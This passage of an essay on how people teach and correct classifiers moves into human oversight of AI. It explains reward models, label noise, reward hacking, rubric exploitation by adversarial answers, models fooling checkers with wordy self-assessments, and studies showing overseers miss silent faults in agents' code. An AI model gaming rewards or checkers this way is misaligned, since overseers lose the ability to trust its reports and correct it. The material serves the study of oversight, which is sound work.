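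These results support instruction more strongly than the MATE study counts against it. The groups were larger, and the advice specified which example to give next, whereas MATE's suggestions were mostly about which search or feature tool to use. But the researchers could give such exact advice only because they knew the learner and the concept, and the screen highlighted the features that mattered, whereas a gardener has no list of those features. The advice that still applies to a gardener is to look for near misses, such as the botanical garden's visitor page.

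People can also improve through practice alone. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021) had 800 online workers teach a learner the coloured regions of 12 simple maps, with eight clicks per map and no explanation of how the learner worked. With a one-nearest-neighbour learner, people did no better than random clicking on the first map but beat it from the second onwards. With a decision tree, they beat random clicking from the start, but their lead over it didn't reliably grow. When the screen didn't show where they had already clicked, people teaching the nearest-neighbour learner didn't beat random clicking until the seventh map.

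Those workers saw the true map and an exact score after every click. Someone teaching a classifier for web pages sees neither, so they will probably learn more slowly from practice.

### Rules for stopping

Research on choosing which examples to label gives little guidance on when to stop. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reviews methods in which ecologists label examples that software selects. It reports that studies rarely state a stopping rule and that most run until they reach a fixed number of labels. *From Selection to Generation* (2025) lists traditional alternatives, such as stopping when the classifier's score on a held-back set no longer rises by some minimum amount, or when its predictions stabilize.

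Settled predictions can still include confident errors, like the one on the orchid page. A flat score can mean that the teacher is stuck. In the MATE study, some beginners used one search method for a long time, and others didn't know what to do once the classifier fitted every label. A teacher whose score has levelled off should try a different search method before concluding that the classifier won't improve.

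Lawyers and medical reviewers who read through a ranked list of documents also have to decide when to stop. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) explains that most of their stopping rules aim for a target recall, such as 70% of the relevant documents. Such a target suits legal cases where one side must hand over documents, but it can force people to keep reading when nothing they find would change their conclusion.

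Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, compare the value of the next document with its cost. The reader continues only if

ρ × EVPI > c,

where c is the cost of reading one more document, ρ is the chance that it contains evidence that matters, and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information, or how much better the decision would be on average if the reader knew the truth. Suppose a patent adviser thinks there is a 2% chance that someone has already published a client's invention, and missing this would cost £50,000. Knowing for certain is worth at most £1,000. If the next document has a 1 in 500 chance of settling the matter, it is worth at most £2. At £5 a document, the adviser should stop. In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, such rules generally gave better results than recall targets, given the costs that the researchers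 assumed.

The method was designed for reading documents, but a teacher can use the same reasoning to decide whether to spend another hour on repairs. If each missed page costs £2 and the teacher's time costs £40 an hour, another hour is worthwhile if it will probably recover more than 20 missed pages.

Running out of time can justify ending the teaching, but it doesn't show that the classifier is good enough to use. The teacher should therefore write down the required precision and recall before starting, because it is tempting to lower them once a classifier exists. Meeting a recall target for a rare concept can be hard to prove. Suppose an improved classifier accepts 2,000 pages, 1,700 of them correctly. The teacher could be 95% confident that its recall is at least 80% after reading about 620 randomly chosen rejected pages and finding no gardening pages among them. But a classifier that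 misses only 100 gardening pages, and so has a recall of 94%, would still fail this test about half the time. If checking that many pages is more trouble than the errors would be, the teacher may sensibly accept a weaker guarantee, as long as users know about it.

### Regression tests and saved versions

Programmers keep a collection of regression tests and rerun all of them after every change to catch repairs that break something else. Yang and colleagues proposed a version for people teaching a classifier, called "test-driven machine teaching". The teacher picks examples and gives the right answers before training begins. The tool warns the teacher if the selection is lopsided, for instance if every example is positive, and shows the classifier's answer for each example after every retraining. The design is sensible, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it with users.

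A page in the training set makes a poor regression test, because a consistent learner will usually get it right even if the repair works for no other page. After finding an error on a botanical garden's page, for example, the teacher can add that page to the training set and put two similar pages on the test list. The list should also include some easy pages, since a bad edit can break those too. Because the teacher picked the pages, the share classified correctly isn't an estimate of accuracy, which still requires testing on a random sample of pages.

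When comparing two versions on a random test, the teacher should count how many pages went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong. If a repair corrects 12 pages and breaks three, the statistical test used earlier for shifts in labelling gives (12 − 3)² / 15 = 5.4. This is above 3.84, so the improvement is probably real. If it corrects six and breaks five, the result is 0.09, and the teacher has no evidence that either version is better.

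Before each repair, the tool should save the labels, word lists, schema and learner settings, with a note of what is about to change and why. A teacher who makes one change at a time, as Yang's consultants did, can then undo a bad change without losing the others. Some learners use random numbers, so retraining on identical labels can give a different classifier. *EasyClassifier* (Hassanat and Altarawneh, 2026), a tool for researchers who don't program, avoids this by using the same random numbers each time and logging every choice.

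The test labels need versions as well. If the teacher changes the concept and updates the labels to match, a score of 84% last week and 81% today are based on different labels. The tool has to score both classifiers against today's labels before the teacher can compare them.

### Evaluation bugs

People can overstate a classifier's accuracy without meaning to by reporting the best of many scores. Suppose a teacher saves 20 versions that are all truly 80% accurate and tests each on 100 pages. If their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 87% by luck alone. Real versions resemble each other, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

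Hassanat and Altarawneh measured this exaggeration on ten public datasets. They compared several learners on half of each dataset and tested the winner on the other half. The common practice overstated balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, by 2.9 percentage points on average and by 9.9 on the dataset of low birth weights, which had only 183 rows before the split. That practice includes preparing the data, for example by filling in missing values, before separating training rows from test rows, but most of the exaggeration came from reporting the same score that was used to pick the winner. When they ran the comparison on random labels, where no learner can do better than 50%, the winner appeared to reach 55.6%. Their tool instead repeats the whole comparison on part of the data and scores the winner on the rest, which cut the average exaggeration to 0.7 points. A teacher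 who keeps two held-back sets, as for checking features, gets the same protection.

Duplicate pages can also inflate the test score. Many websites publish the same news agency article, so one copy may be in the training set and another in the test set. The classifier is then tested on a page it has effectively seen. A sign of this bug is a test score far above the classifier's performance on newly published pages. The tool should find groups of near-identical pages and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

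Some teachers test the classifier only in the situations they taught it, like the people who photographed a spice jar against one background. A perfect score on the first attempt is a sign of this. Before testing, the teacher can list the conditions in which people will use the classifier and add an example of each to the test set, or ask a colleague who hasn't seen the training set to supply the examples.

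A test can also go out of date. If gardening sites start publishing video transcripts, last year's test pages won't include any, and the score will hold steady while users' complaints increase. People can keep the test current by drawing a small random sample of new pages every month and labeling it before they look at the classifier's answers.

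## What this means for human oversight of learned systems

The gardening teacher may label carelessly or write a poor test, but they can nearly always tell whether a page is about gardening. People who oversee larger systems often can't judge the system's answers this way. A language model may write code that its user couldn't have written, or suggest a diagnosis that the doctor hadn't considered.

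The experiments with small classifiers show that people without machine-learning training can find and repair some errors in concepts they know well. Any lesson about correcting a system with more knowledge than they have is an inference, though newer studies of overseers test parts of it.

### What a correction requires

A teacher can repair an error only if they notice it, can tell the case the system got wrong from similar cases it got right, and can express the difference in a form the system will use. In the botanical garden example, the teacher saw that the classifier had accepted the visitor page, knew how that page differed from a pruning guide, and wrote a list of visitor words. These conditions are generalised from many such repairs, not from one experiment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar of researchers from several fields, gives a similar list: people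 must be able to detect the errors, the overseer must be capable of identifying them, and the available interventions must work.

Suppose a gardening assistant that runs on a language model names the wrong disease for a user's roses. The answer is fluent and plausible, and the user has never heard of the disease, so they don't notice the error and wouldn't find it by rereading the answer. The classifier's error on the orchid page was hidden too, but the teacher would have recognised it on opening the page.

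If the assistant offers two diagnoses, the user may be unable to tell which is right. Meek's teacher could settle a disputed label because they knew something about the pages that wasn't available to the learner. In the rose example, the model may have evidence that the user lacks, in which case the feature blindness is the user's and a new word list won't fix it.

An overseer can also sense a fault but have no way to describe it. A nurse who distrusts a patient's risk score may have only a button to reject it, which doesn't record whether the score left out a drug, a symptom or the patient's age. Retraining on that rejection could change this patient's score but leave the fault in place for the next patient.

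### Reward models as taught classifiers

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, which scores its answers. To teach the reward model, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. The usual formula turns the two scores, r(A) and r(B), into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices, much as logistic regression fits labels on pages. The reward model is therefore a classifier taught by many people, who supply little except labels.

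Some of those labels are poor. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates how many labels are wrong in four public collections of comparisons: 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The last figure is hard to take literally, because labels chosen by coin toss would be wrong about 50% of the time. The estimate probably counts some real differences of opinion as errors. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by slips or unclear guidelines, which researchers can fix, from disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experience, which they should record.

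How wrong labels arise can matter more than how many there are. Suppose each pair contains one right and one wrong answer, and the right one is longer in 70% of pairs. One group knows which answer is right but makes random slips on 30% of pairs. Another can't tell which is right and always chooses the longer one, so it also mislabels 30% of pairs.

| Source of the wrong labels | Labels that favour the right answer | Labels that favour the longer answer |
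|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 70% | 58% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 70% | 100% |

Both groups mislabel 30% of the pairs. A reward model trained on the first group's labels can still learn to prefer right answers, because correctness fits those labels better than length does. This is consistent with theoretical work cited in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), according to which moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data has enough structure. A reward model trained on the second group's labels will learn to prefer long answers, and software that looks for labels to which the model assigns a low probability will flag none of the group's errors.

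Length is a well-known surface cue that a reward model can mistakenly learn to favor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the common errors in preference data and recommends comparisons that control for length. An overseer can test for other surface cues by changing one property of an answer and scoring both versions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes instructions for rewriting an answer as a vague overview that sounds comprehensive, and then as a precise answer of about the same length. If the vague version scores higher, the reward model has probably learned the wrong thing.

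Errors do more damage in a reward model than in the gardening classifier, because training pushes the language model towards them. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in 1,000 and scores it above every sound answer. Someone who reads 100 random answers has about a 10% chance of seeing an overrated one. Software that generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score will keep an overrated one 63% of the time. Researchers call exploiting a reward model's errors in this way reward hacking. According to the research that *RubricArmor* (2026) reviews, training against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the score that a better reward model gives.

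### Whether written criteria help

A rubric replaces the single overall judgement with a list of yes-or-no criteria, which a language model checks. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, and s_k is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the reward as

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k.

Rubrics resemble the policies that moderators write for a language model. An overseer can read a rubric much more easily than a reward model's weights. *RubricBench* (2026) explains that splitting a vague idea of quality into checks is supposed to leave less room for reward hacking.

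The rubric can still lack the criterion that matters. If a user asks which of two composts grew more tomatoes but gives figures for only one, the rubric needs to check whether the answer is honest about the missing figures or invents a winner.

| Criterion | Weight | Invented answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the better compost | 2 | yes | no |
| Quotes the figures supplied | 1 | yes | yes |
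| Explains the conclusion | 1 | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Replacing the first criterion with "Points out that figures are missing" reverses the two rewards. This repair takes a few seconds once someone has noticed the gap in the figures.

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics written by language models for requests where an honest answer has to admit a conflict or a lack of evidence. On 45 deliberately hard cases, adversarial answers exploited even the best generator's rubrics 36% of the time. Such answers exploited none of the 45 rubrics that were faithful to a record of what the evidence supported. So written criteria can work very well when their author knows what is missing. The exact rates are less certain, because changing only the automatic verifier's set-up moved the exploitation rate for one generator's rubrics between 33% and 76%.

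An overseer can look for gaps in a rubric by trying to cheat it. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), researchers had a language model write answers that met a rubric but were poor in ways it didn't cover. The worse such an answer can be, the more the rubric leaves out. The overseer also has to repeat the search. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites findings that fixed rubrics become outdated as the language model changes, and that models have fooled the checker with wordy assessments of their own work.

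### Removing features from inside a model

People can't detect a misleading cue from the labels if the cue fits every label. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, relate this to the concern that, in human feedback, an overseer's approval and good behaviour may predict the training labels equally well. They built a small version of the problem by training a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier mostly learned gender even though all the labels were correct.

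To find out what it used, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal values x as a sum of features, of which only a few are active at a time:

x = Σ f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x).

Here v_i is the pattern of values for feature i, f_i(x) is how active the feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is what the autoencoder fails to capture. The software then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. If removing a feature lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises by log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, so the feature matters to the prediction.

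This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the passages that activated it most and looked at the words it made more or less likely. They removed 55 that they judged irrelevant to a person's profession, such as those that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
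|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labels instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining on the original, unbalanced labels, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. Human judgement also compared well with software that used gender labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Both methods gave 88.5% accuracy on profession, but accuracy for the worst-served group was lower with the automatic method, at 62.9%.

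This is the best evidence here that people can correct a fault inside a network without any example that exposes it. But the people who did so were the researchers, who had planted the fault and knew about autoencoders. The language model behind the classifier was tiny by current standards, with 70 million weights, and gender is an easy cue to recognise. Overseers can't judge the relevance of a feature that represents something they have no concept of. Removing features also can't add a distinction the classifier never learned, or remove a cue in ε(x), the part the autoencoder doesn't capture.

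The number of features soon becomes a problem. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies the same technique to a reward model, where some features are numbered above 60,000. The paper describes reading them by hand as infeasible and uses GPT-4o to write the descriptions. An overseer who works from those descriptions depends on GPT-4o having described the reward model's features correctly.

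In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how one team has since turned to more practical work, choosing tasks on current models where researchers can measure whether an interpretability method helps with a safety problem. The biographies experiment also has a measurable result, but it is encouraging only for faults that a person can name.

### Dividing a hard judgement into parts

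An overseer who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge its parts. Suppose a language model recommends a pesticide for a school's tomato beds. A caretaker who doesn't know how to choose a pesticide can still check the product's label to see whether it allows use on tomatoes, whether the recommended dose is within the limit, and how many days must pass before harvest.

The Sudoku classifier judged rows, columns and blocks separately and succeeded, although errors in its parts accumulated. That is a reason to try checking a recommendation in parts. But Sudoku's rules list every part to check, whereas the caretaker's three checks may leave something out. If the school keeps beehives beside the beds, for example, all three checks can come out right and the recommendation can still be wrong. Someone who doesn't know the subject is the least likely to notice a missing check, and if the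 model generates the checks, the list may be incomplete from the start.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested people on a related task, checking the multi-step work of AI agents. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

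Speed is a benefit because an overseer who checks a task in six minutes instead of nine can review 50% more tasks in the same time and still catch the same share of errors in each. The extra confidence is a drawback because nothing in the results justified it. Participants' ideas of what counted as correct also changed as they worked, so a list of requirements written at the start of a task may not match what they want by the end.

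### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system suggests. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

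Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it does not require that they be able to change how the system treats later cases. A recruiter who overrides the system's rejection of an application has complied, even if the system goes on rejecting similar applicants for the same bad reason.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. If each person would catch 40% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 64%. If they both missed the same false matches, together they would still catch only 40%.

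These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their starting date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

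The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, mentions only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Oversight will be hard to standardise in any case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. For example, an inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but it takes an experiment to find out whether people know when to press it.

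### Whether overseers catch errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they had a written list of every requirement.

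Participants fixed 28% of these silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. This feedback may have helped, but everyone received it, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice. When participants missed a fault, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

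Participants readily spotted faulty code when a check failed and a comment described the problem, but their alertness may not have lasted. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Listing the parts of a judgement may not be enough, because even with written requirements, people still had to think of a test that would expose the fault, and many ran only generic checks.

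Doctors have similar trouble. In a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other half. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was nearly 29 percentage points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

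Warnings about particular cases seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, again with errors in half the recommendations. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The light helps an overseer notice an error only if the other models don't share it.

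Overseers can also miss unfairness. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice just as often whether or not the developers had programmed the system to be fair. An unfair pattern may not show in any single application, so reviewing decisions one at a time is a poor way to find it.

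*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks, and the studies above do too. Real overseers may be more careful when a mistake has consequences, or less careful after months of correct answers. The researchers also knew the right answer in every coding task and medical case, and they measured how often people miss errors they could have caught. They didn't measure how well people catch errors beyond their knowledge, though worse results are a reasonable guess.

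### Whether subject experts should make the corrections

Knowledge of the subject seems to help people catch errors, which is the best argument for giving subject experts the means to correct learned systems. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with a similar pattern, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

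Domain experts also know which differences matter. The people who judged features in the biographies experiment needed to know what a nurse does, and that part of the work required no mathematics. If only engineers can change a system, a radiologist who finds a fault has to explain it to an engineer who may misunderstand it and has other requests to deal with.

The argument against relying on experts' corrections is that they can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a month, of which its overseer can recognise 40. Once the system has learned from the correction of those 40, the overseer finds no more errors and the system appears to be fixed, but it still makes 60 errors a month that the overseer can't recognise. With a reward model the result could be worse, because training may replace errors that people notice with errors that they don't. Even the most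 experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion, and programmers who missed a fault were usually confident that their code was right.

This objection is a good reason to distrust a record of corrections, but a weak reason to take the tools away from experts, since people who know less about the subject would probably miss more. An organisation can let experts make the corrections and measure what they overlook, for example by planting known errors among the system's real answers. If a radiologist catches eight of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 40%. If they also found 12 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 30 in total, and they missed about 18.

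That estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Somebody also has to know that the planted answers are wrong, so the method can't count errors that nobody in the organisation would recognise.
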